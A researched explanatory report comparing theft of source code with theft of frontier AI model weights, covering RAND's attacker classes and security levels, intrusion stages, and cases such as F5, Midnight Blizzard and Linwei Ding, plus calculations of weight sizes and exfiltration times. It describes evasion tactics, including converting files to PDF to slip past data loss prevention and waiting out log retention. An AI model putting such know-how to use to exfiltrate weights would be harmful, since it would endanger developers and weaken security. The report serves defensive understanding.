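# Stealing source code and stealing frontier model weights: how the two differ

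## What does a thief take when stealing source code, and what when stealing model weights?

Source code is the text that programmers write to tell a computer what to do. Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training and uses to compute its answers. Companies store both as files, and both attract thieves because they cost far more to produce than to copy. Stealing them means copying them without permission. The owner still has the originals, so there are no missing files to reveal the theft.

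Intruders have taken source code from technology companies for more than fifteen years. The weights of frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time) are a newer target. A company that develops such models has code, weights and know-how about building them, and an intruder in its network may want any of these. Much of the vocabulary for such thefts comes from two reports by RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) covers the weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the same approach to the know-how.

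### Source code and its repository

People can read source code, so a thief who has it can see how the program works, change it and search it for security flaws.

Companies keep their code in a repository, which stores the current files and the history of changes to them. Each saved change, or commit, records which lines changed, who changed them and when, usually with a short note on why. In Git, the most widely used system of this kind, copying a repository normally copies the whole history too. A thief can therefore often look through the older versions and find a password that a programmer pasted into a file and deleted a year ago. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits on GitHub, a popular host for repositories, contain unprotected secrets.

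A thief who copies source code does not yet have a working product. For many programs, a compiler must first translate the code into instructions a processor can execute, and the build usually uses libraries that other people wrote. The program then needs its settings and, if it is an online service, its databases and servers. A stolen copy of a search engine's code, for instance, lacks the index of the web that makes the engine useful.

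### Weights, and what it takes to run them

Nevo and colleagues use "weights" for all the learnable parameters that training produces. A small example shows what these are. A language model consists of layers, and each layer holds one or more tables of numbers. Take a toy layer that receives two numbers and passes on three:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Output 2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
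| Output 3 | 0.25 | 3.0 |

For each row, the computer multiplies each input by the number in its column and adds the results. If input A is 4 and input B is 1, output 1 is 0.5 × 4 − 1.0 × 1 = 1, output 2 is 8, and output 3 is 0.25 × 4 + 3.0 × 1 = 4. The six numbers in the table are the layer's weights. Many layers also add a constant to each output, and a simple function usually transforms the results before later layers use them. A table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million weights, and a frontier model contains many large tables.

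Nobody writes these numbers by hand. They start out more or less random, and training corrects them step by step. Suppose output 3 was 4 but should have been 5. The training software works out how strongly each weight affects the error. Input A was four times as large as input B, so the weight on A receives four times the correction. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on A rises from 0.25 to 0.29 and the weight on B from 3.0 to 3.01, and the same inputs now give 4.17. For a language model, the correct answer in the main phase of training is the next piece of text in the training data. A training cluster (the linked machines on which developers train a model) makes these corrections over enormous quantities of text. Nevo and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took thousands of GPU-years. A GPU is the type of chip that does most of this computation. A programmer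 can follow the logic of a stolen source file but can learn little about how a model works by reading its weights.

Hardware fails during long training runs, so developers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment, often with the extra data needed to resume training. Training a single model can therefore produce a series of copies.

To get answers from stolen weights, a thief also needs inference code, the software that loads the weights and carries out the multiplications in the right order. This code has to match the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers. The thief also needs the model's tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads (tokens, about four for every three English words) and gives each a number. That number picks out a row in the model's first table, so a tokenizer with a different numbering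 would feed the model the wrong rows. Finally, the thief needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed to run the model at a useful rate. Developers call a machine that does all this an inference server.

Nevo and colleagues name only two things a thief needs to abuse stolen weights. One is computing power, which they estimate cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens in 2024. The other is the architecture, which they think a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. They leave out the inference code and the tokenizer, presumably because a competent thief could write, find or steal these fairly easily.

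### Algorithmic insights

Besides code and weights, an AI company might lose algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some concern training itself, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Others apply after the main training run, such as using human ratings to teach a model to follow instructions. Still others make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its output. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

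A training recipe may exist at once as code in a repository, as an internal document and as knowledge in its developers' heads, and each form can be stolen in a different way. Access to a model's weights can also reveal some of the innovations that went into it, so the assets overlap. Someone who steals an AI company's training code also gets the insights it contains, but probably doesn't learn what the researchers tried and abandoned, knowledge that RAND's experts also considered valuable.

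An insight's exposure depends on how complex it is, how many people need it for their work, where it is recorded and whether outsiders can detect it from the product's behaviour. Its appeal to a thief depends on how easily it transfers to other models and how long it will stay ahead of rivals' own discoveries. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an insight's strategic value does not correlate strongly with how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop pointed out that something as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call.

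### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

How hard these assets are to steal depends on the attacker. Nevo and colleagues sort attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), according to the people, time, money and prior access the attacker has. Each class has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), which is the protection needed to stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the attacker classes but use separate security scales for weights (WSL) and insights (ISL). The table gives the upper limit for each class and one measure from each scale.

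| Class and matching level | Size of the operation | Example for weights | Example for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Best-effort encryption of the weights | Intrusion detection systems |
| 2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops | Sharing on a need-to-know basis |
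| 3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Staff use weights only through software that hinders copying | Formal compartments with code names |
| 4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory during use | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
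| 5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for production use | Nobody works in more than one top compartment |

Class 3 includes both disgruntled employees and criminal syndicates, although an employee has far less money and expertise than a syndicate and starts with access that the syndicate lacks. RAND groups them because robust defence against either costs about the same.

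Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and the insight scale builds on the weight scale, so ISL2 requires the measures of WSL2. Within that requirement, a company can set different targets for the two assets. It might protect its weights at WSL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thought attackers were more likely to go after the weights.

RAND also claims less for the higher security levels. A system at SL1 can "likely thwart" amateurs, whereas a system at SL5 could only plausibly be said to stop most of the operations in question. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues considered SL5 out of reach, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models and argues that developers could build them today with proven technologies. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and it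 does not cover training.

Both scales are based on expert judgement. For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 distinct techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each technique against an average technology company with basic protections. For the 2026 report, RAND consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and interviewed eight experts in more depth. Most of this group were security specialists, and only one was an expert in AI research. Their judgements were more than a year old when RAND published the report in July 2026.

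The estimates are more reliable for some classes of attacker than for others. The experts of 2024 largely agreed about the weaker attackers and the lower security levels, but they differed widely about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The 2026 report lists 44 attack vectors, of which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 38 as inherited from the 2024 list and six as new. The new ones arise because people can communicate an insight, and include drawing it out of an employee in conversation and reading it over someone's shoulder. The two lists do not match row for row, however. Password guessing and distillation (training one model to imitate another from its answers) have their own entries only in the 2024 list, while seduction and leakage through coding assistants have theirs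 only in the 2026 list. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how much harder insights are to protect.

Neither scale was designed specifically for source code. Nevo and colleagues explicitly excluded it, and the 2026 report covers code only as one of the places where insights are stored. The insight scale is the closest available measure for an AI company's code, but it fits an ordinary software company's code less well.

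### The stages of an intrusion

An attack vector is a single technique, and a real theft usually combines several in sequence. Security specialists often call this sequence a kill chain. Published versions divide it differently, but five stages are enough to describe the theft of data.

A theft begins when the intruder gains control of a first machine or account, for example by deceiving an employee or exploiting software that nobody has updated. This is often the easy part. The experts whom Nevo and colleagues consulted gave even an amateur a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success with social engineering (manipulating staff into helping), and gave attackers at OC3 and above a chance of more than 80 per cent. These estimates are for one step towards the weights, not a completed theft.

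The first account an intruder gets into rarely gives access to anything valuable, so the intruder moves to other machines and accounts and gains more permissions (lateral movement). The intruder then finds out where the organisation keeps the target files and who can open them, gathers those files in a place from which they can be sent (collection), and moves them out of the victim's systems (exfiltration). The time between entry and discovery is called dwell time. An intruder who needs longer than that to finish will probably leave with only part of the material, or with nothing.

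Not every thief goes through all the stages. An employee with legitimate access can start at collection, and a thief can pass on a simple insight in conversation without sending anything over the network.

### Four points of comparison

Source code and model weights differ in size, which affects how long exfiltration takes and how conspicuous it is. Nevo and colleagues assume that frontier weights run to terabytes. Code and weights also differ in how many copies exist and how many people have access to them. Programmers have to read code to change it, while most uses of a model do not require anyone to read its weights freely.

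The remaining two differences concern the value of a complete theft and of a partial one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge that a complete set of weights gives the thief a capability that can be used at once, whereas an insight helps a sufficiently equipped thief build model after model. The value of a part matters when defenders interrupt a theft midway. The thief may learn a technique or find a password in a single source file, but can't get answers to questions from a single table of weights taken from the middle of a model.

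## What do the known thefts of source code and of weights look like?

Most public information about stolen source code comes from blog posts and regulatory filings by the companies that lost it, which leave out a good deal. Court records give more detail, but they exist only when prosecutors have someone to charge. Journalists fill some of the gaps, often using anonymous sources. There is much less public information about stolen weights, and the two best-known cases are leaks by people who had permission to hold the files.

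### State intruders and source code

Operation Aurora was a campaign against Google and other large companies that lasted from mid-2009 through December of that year, according to Middleton's *Operation Aurora*. Google discovered it in mid-December and went public on 12 January. In *A new approach to China* (2010), Google traced the attack to China and counted at least twenty other targets, in industries from finance to chemicals. It wrote that it had lost intellectual property, but it did not mention source code or explain how the intruders got in. It gave more detail about the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and considered access to them a primary goal of the attack. The intruders seem to have reached two accounts, where they saw account details and subject lines but not the messages themselves.

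A day after the announcement, *Google's response to being attacked by China* (Esler, 2010) attributed the break-in to spear phishing, meaning deceptive messages written for particular recipients. In April 2010 the New York Times published a fuller account from a person with direct knowledge of Google's investigation. According to this person, an employee in China had clicked on a link in an instant message that led to a malicious website. From that employee's computer the intruders reached the machines of a group of developers at Google's headquarters in California, and then the repository those developers used. They targeted the system that checks users' passwords across Google's services, and the raid on it took less than two days. If this single unnamed source is right, the intruders found the code by first finding the developers who worked on it.

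Ten years later, intruders working for Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, attacked through a supplier, hiding malicious code in updates to network-management software from the Texas company SolarWinds. Customers installed the updates themselves, and Microsoft was one of them. Microsoft disclosed on 31 December 2020 that one internal account had been used to view code in a number of repositories, in a notice quoted in Vumetric's *SolarWinds Hackers Stole Some Source Code for Microsoft Azure, Exchange, Intune* (2021). Vumetric reports that Microsoft had found and removed malicious SolarWinds files from its own systems earlier that month. The intruders therefore probably got in through the tainted update, although Microsoft's final report did not trace the steps from the update to the account.

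That report, Microsoft (2021), describes in unusual detail what the intruders did in the repositories. They first viewed a source file in late November 2020 and lost their access when Microsoft noticed unusual activity in December and secured the accounts. They kept trying to get back in until early January. In nearly all the repositories they entered, they ran a search and opened only a few of the files it returned. They downloaded code from a small number of repositories, covering parts of Azure (Microsoft's cloud platform), Intune (which manages companies' devices) and Exchange (its email server). They never got into all the repositories for any one product or service. Their search terms suggest they were mainly looking for passwords and other secrets in the code. Microsoft checked current and older versions of the repositories and found no working production credentials. The intruders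 may have been inside the company well before November, because SolarWinds had been distributing the tainted updates since the spring.

The same Russian group, which Microsoft now calls Midnight Blizzard, returned three years later. In its first notice, in January 2024, Microsoft attributed the break-in to password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. The group got into an old test account this way, and from there it reached the company's email. According to Fortune's *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (2024), it got into the accounts of senior executives in November 2023. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January, so the group had between six and ten weeks to read and copy messages.

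In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen email to get into other systems and had accessed some source code repositories. Some customers and Microsoft staff had emailed each other passwords or similar secrets, which the group was trying to use. Microsoft did not say which repositories the group had accessed or whether it had copied anything from them.

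In this case, dwell time understates how long the attack lasted. The group's password spraying grew as much as tenfold between January and February, and on 8 March, eight weeks after the discovery, Microsoft was still trying to evict the group. The stolen messages also included correspondence with US government agencies, some of it containing login details. This prompted an emergency directive to those agencies (CSIAC's *ED 24-02* gives the text).

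The longest known intrusion of the four was at F5, a Seattle company whose BIG-IP products direct and secure network traffic for many large organisations. The most reliable source is F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US securities rules require listed companies to file after a serious incident, with legal penalties for false statements. F5 learned on 9 August 2025 that intruders, whom it believed to be working for a state, had long-term access to its BIG-IP development environment and to a platform where its engineers store knowledge. They had copied portions of the BIG-IP source code and information about security flaws that F5 was still working on. Some of the files also contained configuration details for a small percentage of customers. F5 found no evidence that anyone had changed its code. It did not say how much data was copied or when the intruders first got in.

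People whom F5 had briefed told Bloomberg that in late 2023 the intruders broke in through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet against the advice F5 gives its customers (Insurance Journal, 2025). The intruders then moved into the company's virtual machines (simulated computers, many of which can share one physical server) and did almost nothing for more than a year. One of the sources said they waited because logs are expensive to keep and many companies delete them after about a year, so an intruder who waits that long can outlast the evidence of the break-in.

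If the account is accurate, the intruders had about twenty months before F5 noticed them. F5 declined to comment on the account. The Express Tribune, citing an earlier Bloomberg report, says F5's representatives told customers that the intruders were inside for at least twelve months, which is consistent with the longer figure. The unnamed sources also blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, and a Chinese official called the claim groundless.

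The theft worried governments because BIG-IP runs in so many other organisations' networks. According to The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that the stolen material gave the intruders "a technical advantage to exploit F5 devices and software". The agency gave federal agencies until 22 October to install F5's updates. A week after the disclosure, F5's security chief conceded in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that the company's controls had been "uneven". He had seen no sign of anyone publishing the stolen files or exploiting the flaws described in them. That is weak reassurance, since a state service that wanted to use the flaws would have good reason to do so quietly.

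Google, Microsoft and F5 did not publish how much data was taken in any of these four intrusions. Only Microsoft, for the 2020 intrusion, and F5 described what was taken in any detail. In both cases the intruders took portions of the code, and the most useful items may have been small, such as a password or a note about an unfixed flaw. Intruders cannot as easily take only the useful part of a model's weights.

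### Lapsus$ and the published archives

Criminals who steal code for extortion have reason to show what they have, so their thefts are easier to measure. Lapsus$, a loose group that included several teenagers, broke into technology companies in 2021 and 2022 and threatened to publish what it found. In March 2022 it released an archive of code from some 250 Microsoft projects, including parts of the Bing search engine, Bing Maps and the voice assistant Cortana. The archive was about 37 gigabytes (GB) unpacked.

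Microsoft confirmed that Lapsus$ had taken over one account with limited access. Its investigators were already looking into that account when the group boasted of the break-in, and they interrupted the group mid-operation. Without the boast, the archive might have been larger. Microsoft played down the loss, saying it does not rely on keeping its code secret for security.

According to Microsoft, the group bought stolen passwords, paid employees of its targets or their suppliers for access, and took over people's phone numbers to get past login checks. Once inside, it searched repositories and collaboration tools for more passwords, much as the SolarWinds intruders had done.

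The group published about 190 GB from another victim, Samsung, which confirmed the loss of source code for its Galaxy devices. Anyone could check the size of that archive. The group also claimed to have a terabyte from the chip company Nvidia, which confirmed a theft of employee passwords and proprietary information but not the amount. That figure is less reliable because it comes only from the thieves, who had reason to exaggerate while trying to frighten Nvidia into paying.

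### Linwei Ding and Google's AI files

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was by an insider, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. His work on software for Google's supercomputing data centres gave him legitimate access to confidential material about them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied files to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

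His method was simple. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* quotes the prosecutors' account: he copied data from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to his own account. Google had data loss prevention software, which watches for confidential files leaving the network, but this detour allegedly got round it. A PDF made from a note no longer looks like the original file, although a reader loses little. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the collection to his own computer. He also had an intern use his badge at Google's offices while he was pitching his company in China, according to KQED, a broadcaster cited in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

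The indictment alleges that Google didn't find the uploads until around the turn of the year, about nineteen months after the first one. It found them after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company.

Published figures for the size of the theft vary widely. The US Department of Justice alleged more than 500 unique files in its first indictment, in March 2024, and more than 1,000, or about twenty a week on average, in its second, in February 2025. At the trial, prosecutors spoke of more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing Reuters, gives about 14,000 pages in total, only 105 of them with trade secrets. Some of the gap comes from counting files in one place and pages in another, but the two counts of pages with trade secrets, 2,000 and 105,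 are hard to reconcile. Even 14,000 pages would be a small amount of data, some tens of megabytes as plain text.

The files covered Google's custom AI chips, its GPU systems, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one training cluster. None of the trade secrets in the case was a set of model weights. The stolen material was mostly technical know-how about building and running AI supercomputers. Much of it concerned hardware, so it falls partly outside RAND's definition of algorithmic insights.

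Ding's lawyers said that he had copied personal notes to help him remember his work, and that many of the documents were open to a large number of Google's employees and contractors. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anybody. In January 2026, the jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft would do so. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding had intended or known that he would benefit the Chinese government, but left the trade secret convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

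On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The sentencing guidelines suggested no more than six months, which the judge thought too lenient for a theft he described as systematic and brazen. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department wants the espionage counts restored. In October the US State Department sanctioned his company and four other Chinese firms, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

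### LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights only to researchers who applied and were approved, on condition that they use them only for non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted a link to a torrent of the whole set on the message board 4chan. Everyone who downloads a torrent can also share its files with others, so there was no central copy for Meta to take down. The torrent contained four models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, and came to about 220 GB.

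Meta had given complete copies of the models to people outside its control, so one recipient could leak them by ignoring the conditions, without anyone breaking into the company. Meta asked websites to remove copies but kept offering the models to researchers. It never publicly named the source of the leak.

The Miqu leak began in much the same way. In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model under that name on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French AI company. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer, and said the model was an old one that Mistral had built by retraining Meta's openly available Llama 2.

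The posted files were quantised, meaning they used fewer bits per parameter than the original, and the largest was just under 50 GB. Mensch added that the leaked version carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a copy. Mistral left the files online, and Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit the company.

Both leaks involved models that their developers had already decided to share with selected outsiders, and neither loss was serious for the developer. The leaks are therefore poor evidence of how hard it would be to steal a flagship model from its developer.

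In a less famous case, an outsider stole both source code and weights. NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-generated stories and images, told its users in October 2022 that someone had broken into its GitHub account and other repositories and taken source code. The material that then circulated online, about 50 GB in the first instalment, included the weights of its image generator. These were not frontier weights, since NovelAI had built the generator by modifying Stable Diffusion, a freely available model, but the company had kept its version private. A small company that stores code and weights in connected places can lose both in one intrusion.

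### The record for closed frontier models

As of October 2026, no developer, court or government agency appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and offers the model only as a service.

The closest publicly known intrusion took place at OpenAI in early 2023. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker stole know-how, as Ding did, but according to the report did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but made no public announcement, partly because no customer data was involved. The company believed the hacker was a private individual, and it did not inform the FBI.

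The missing confirmation is only weak evidence of safety. The LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI leaks are publicly known because somebody put the files online. A state service or a competitor that stole a frontier model would probably keep it private, and the public would hear of the theft only if the victim noticed it and chose or was required to report it. F5 apparently took about twenty months to notice its intruders, and Google missed Ding's uploads for more than a year. Both were technology companies with security staff, and F5 sells security products.

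The duty to report has gaps too. F5 had to file a notice with the securities regulator because its shares trade on a US stock exchange, but the Justice Department approved a delay, so the public learned of the theft 67 days after the company did. A privately owned AI developer has no duty to file such a notice. In 2010 Google called its own disclosure an "unusual step".

There are also reasons to think the record is not badly wrong. A theft of frontier weights would interest prosecutors, intelligence agencies and journalists, and secrets of this kind tend to come out, as the OpenAI case did. Fewer capable groups may also have tried when developers held fewer models worth the risk. The evidence suggests that such thefts have not been both common and conspicuous, but it cannot show that none has happened.

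### The cases side by side

The table marks entries that are based on press reports and unnamed sources. It does not include thefts that nobody discovered or that the victims never disclosed.

| Case | Way in | Time before discovery | What the thief took or reached | Published volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora at Google, 2009 | Link in a message to an employee (press) | Not public; under two days in the password system (press) | Intellectual property; password-system code (press) | None |
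| SolarWinds intruders at Microsoft, 2020 | Probably a tainted software update | Weeks from the first file viewed; entry date not public | Parts of the Azure, Intune and Exchange code | None |
| Lapsus$ at Microsoft, 2022 | One compromised account | Not public; Microsoft interrupted the theft | Parts of the Bing, Bing Maps and Cortana code | About 37 GB |
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | An employee's own access | About 19 months from the first upload | Documents on AI chips and cluster software | From 500 to over 1,000 files; from 2,000 to 14,000 pages |
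| Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft, 2023–2024 | Guessed password on an old test account | Six to ten weeks | Email, then access to some source code repositories | None |
| F5, disclosed 2025 | F5's own software, exposed to the internet (press) | About 20 months (press) | Portions of the BIG-IP code, notes on unfixed flaws | None |
| NovelAI, 2022 | Break-in at its code repositories | Not public | Source code and image-model weights | Some 50 GB in the first instalment |
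| LLaMA, 2023 | Access that Meta had granted | Leak public about a week after the announcement | Weights of four models | About 220 GB |
| Miqu, 2024 | Access that Mistral had granted to a customer | Not public; Mistral confirmed it within days of the posting | Reduced-precision weights of one model | Just under 50 GB for the largest file |

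## How much data must be copied in each case?

The amount of data copied in a code theft depends mostly on what the thief chooses to take, while the amount in a weight theft depends on the number of parameters (individual weights) and how precisely the thief stores each one. The code that Lapsus$ published from Samsung came to about 190 GB, and the LLaMA torrent was a similar size, at about 220 GB. But LLaMA's largest model had 65 billion parameters, and the largest models that developers published in 2026 have more than 2 trillion.

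### Source code

A line of source code averages roughly 40 characters of one byte each, so a million lines take up about 40 megabytes (MB), as much as ten or so phone photos.

A whole repository is usually much larger. Microsoft's *Work with large repositories*, a guide for programmers, gives a long history and large binary files as the two main causes. Binary files are non-text files, such as images, videos and compiled programs. A single video can take up more space than thousands of source files combined.

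According to GitHub's *Measuring the many sizes of a Git repository* (2018), programmers often use a repository's size to mean the disk space Git needs for the whole history in compressed form. That figure also indicates how long a full copy takes. Git reduces it by storing many versions of a file only as differences from another version. This works well for text, since most changes affect a few lines, but it often works badly for binary files. Scherer (2021) discovered by accident that his copy of the repository for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, took up 9.1 GB because an old setting stopped Git from compressing larger files in the usual way. After he changed the setting, it took up 1.9 GB.

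The Windows repository is at the large end of the range. Microsoft's *The largest Git repo on the planet* (2017) put it at about 3.5 million files and 300 GB. At 40 bytes a line, 300 GB would be 7.5 billion lines, or almost two million for each of the 4,000 or so engineers on the Windows team, so most of the repository's data is probably not current program text.

Microsoft wrote software that downloads a file only when an engineer needs it, so its own engineers did not copy the whole repository. With this software, four out of five engineers could set up a working copy in about two minutes. Git also offers a shallow copy, which leaves out older history.

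A useful theft of source code has no minimum size. A thief can be selective, as the SolarWinds intruders were at Microsoft, and a password of the kind they were looking for takes up only a few dozen bytes. Someone who wants the current program can skip the version history, but someone looking for deleted passwords needs it.

A copy of source code has to be exact, because a compiler will reject a program with a missing bracket, and one wrong digit can change what the program does. Thieves can still shrink the code to a fraction of its size with ordinary compression software, which restores every character when the file is unpacked.

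### Weights

The size of a model's weights follows from a simple formula:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The toy layer with six weights described earlier takes up 12 bytes at 16 bits per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Mistral Large 4 is about this size, with 1.05 trillion parameters (Mistral, 2026).

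Quantising a model to fewer bits, as someone had done with the leaked Miqu files, makes its weights less exact. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantising to 4 bits rounds each weight to the nearest available value. Suppose the 16 values for the toy layer run from −3 to 3 in equal steps of 0.4. The weight of 0.25 then becomes 0.2, the weight of 3.0 stays the same, and output 3 falls from 4 to 3.8. Output 1 changes more, from 1 to 1.4, because a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.6. In a large model, many such errors partly cancel out. Practical formats also choose their values more carefully than this and give each small group of weights its own scale.

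Developers of closed frontier models generally don't publish parameter counts or file sizes, but the formula can be checked against open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot described it as the largest open-weight model at the time, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*, which says the largest previous Chinese models had 1.6 trillion.

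Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, is the best test because it is available in several formats. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide to running the model with the inference software vLLM, lists the size of each format. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the size of the files for Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, gives the size for an earlier Moonshot model. The table converts vLLM's figures from binary terabytes, each about 1.1 TB, to ordinary terabytes.

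| Model | Parameters | Main storage format | Size by the formula | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 16 bits | 4.8 TB | 4.89 TB |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 8 bits | 2.4 TB | 2.50 TB |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 4 bits, two versions | 1.2 TB | 1.45 TB and 1.59 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 8 bits | 1.0 TB | 0.96 TB |

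At 16 and 8 bits, the formula's estimates are within about 4 per cent of the published sizes. At 4 bits, the real files are 11 to 33 per cent larger than estimated, partly because they also hold the scales and partly because developers do not store every weight at 4 bits. According to NVIDIA (2026), K3 uses 4-bit weights for its experts and 16-bit weights for attention. Experts are the many sub-networks of which the model uses only a few for each token, and attention is the mechanism that relates the tokens of a text to one another. K3 averages about 4.5 bits per parameter. DeepSeek stores the experts of its V4-Pro model at 4 bits and most of the rest at 8.

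K3's published weights are mainly 4-bit. NVIDIA notes that Moonshot used 4-bit weights during the later stages of training, which trained the model to work at that precision. Anyone stealing such a model would have to copy only about a quarter as much data as for a 16-bit version. If closed frontier models have similar parameter counts, their weights take up between 1.5 and 6 TB, depending on the format.

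A training checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone. Training software commonly uses a 16-bit copy of each weight for most calculations and applies corrections to a more precise 32-bit copy. It also keeps two 32-bit running averages for each weight, one of its recent corrections and one of their squares, which help determine the size of the next correction. The 32-bit copy and the two averages take up 12 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 bytes for the 16-bit copy, so a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is 12 to 14 TB. Other training methods need less. Muon, which Moonshot used to train Kimi K2, keeps only one average for most weights and would reduce the total to 8 to 10 TB.

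A thief doesn't need to copy the averages. They only help a training run resume smoothly, and the model does not use them to compute answers. A thief who wants to train the model further can start new averages from zero. Developers who adapt open-weight models do this routinely, because the published files normally contain only weights. The thief does need the tokenizer and the inference code, but these add only some megabytes.

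### Transfer times

Transfer time is the size in bits divided by the connection speed. The table gives three speeds: 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s), which is slow even for a home connection; 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), a fast office line; and 100 Gbit/s, which is found inside data centres. Real transfers take somewhat longer because addressing and error correction use some of the capacity.

| Material | Size | 10 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s |
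|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million lines of code | 40 MB | 32 seconds | 0.3 seconds | under 0.01 seconds |
| Linux kernel repository | 1.9 GB | 25 minutes | 15 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Lapsus$ archive of Microsoft code | 37 GB | 8 hours | 5 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Windows repository | 300 GB | 2.8 days | 40 minutes | 24 seconds |
| Trillion-parameter model, 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 4.6 days | 1.1 hours | 40 seconds |
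| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 14.4 days | 3.5 hours | 2.1 minutes |
| Trillion-parameter model, 16 bits | 2 TB | 18.5 days | 4.4 hours | 2.7 minutes |
| Full checkpoint of the same model | 14 TB | 130 days | 31 hours | 19 minutes |

The 16-bit model is 50,000 times the size of the million-line program, but the 4-bit version is less than twice the size of the Windows repository. A company that watches only for unusually large transfers might find it hard to tell a stolen model from a very large repository. Known cases suggest that thieves usually take only parts of a repository, which makes this overlap less important.

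Size alone also protects model weights less than it might seem to, because intruders can go unnoticed for weeks or months. The group that broke into Microsoft's email in late 2023 had at least six weeks before the company noticed, and the intruders at F5 apparently had about twenty months. Copying 2 TB at 10 Mbit/s takes about eighteen and a half days of continuous transfer, so either period would be long enough if nobody noticed the transfer.

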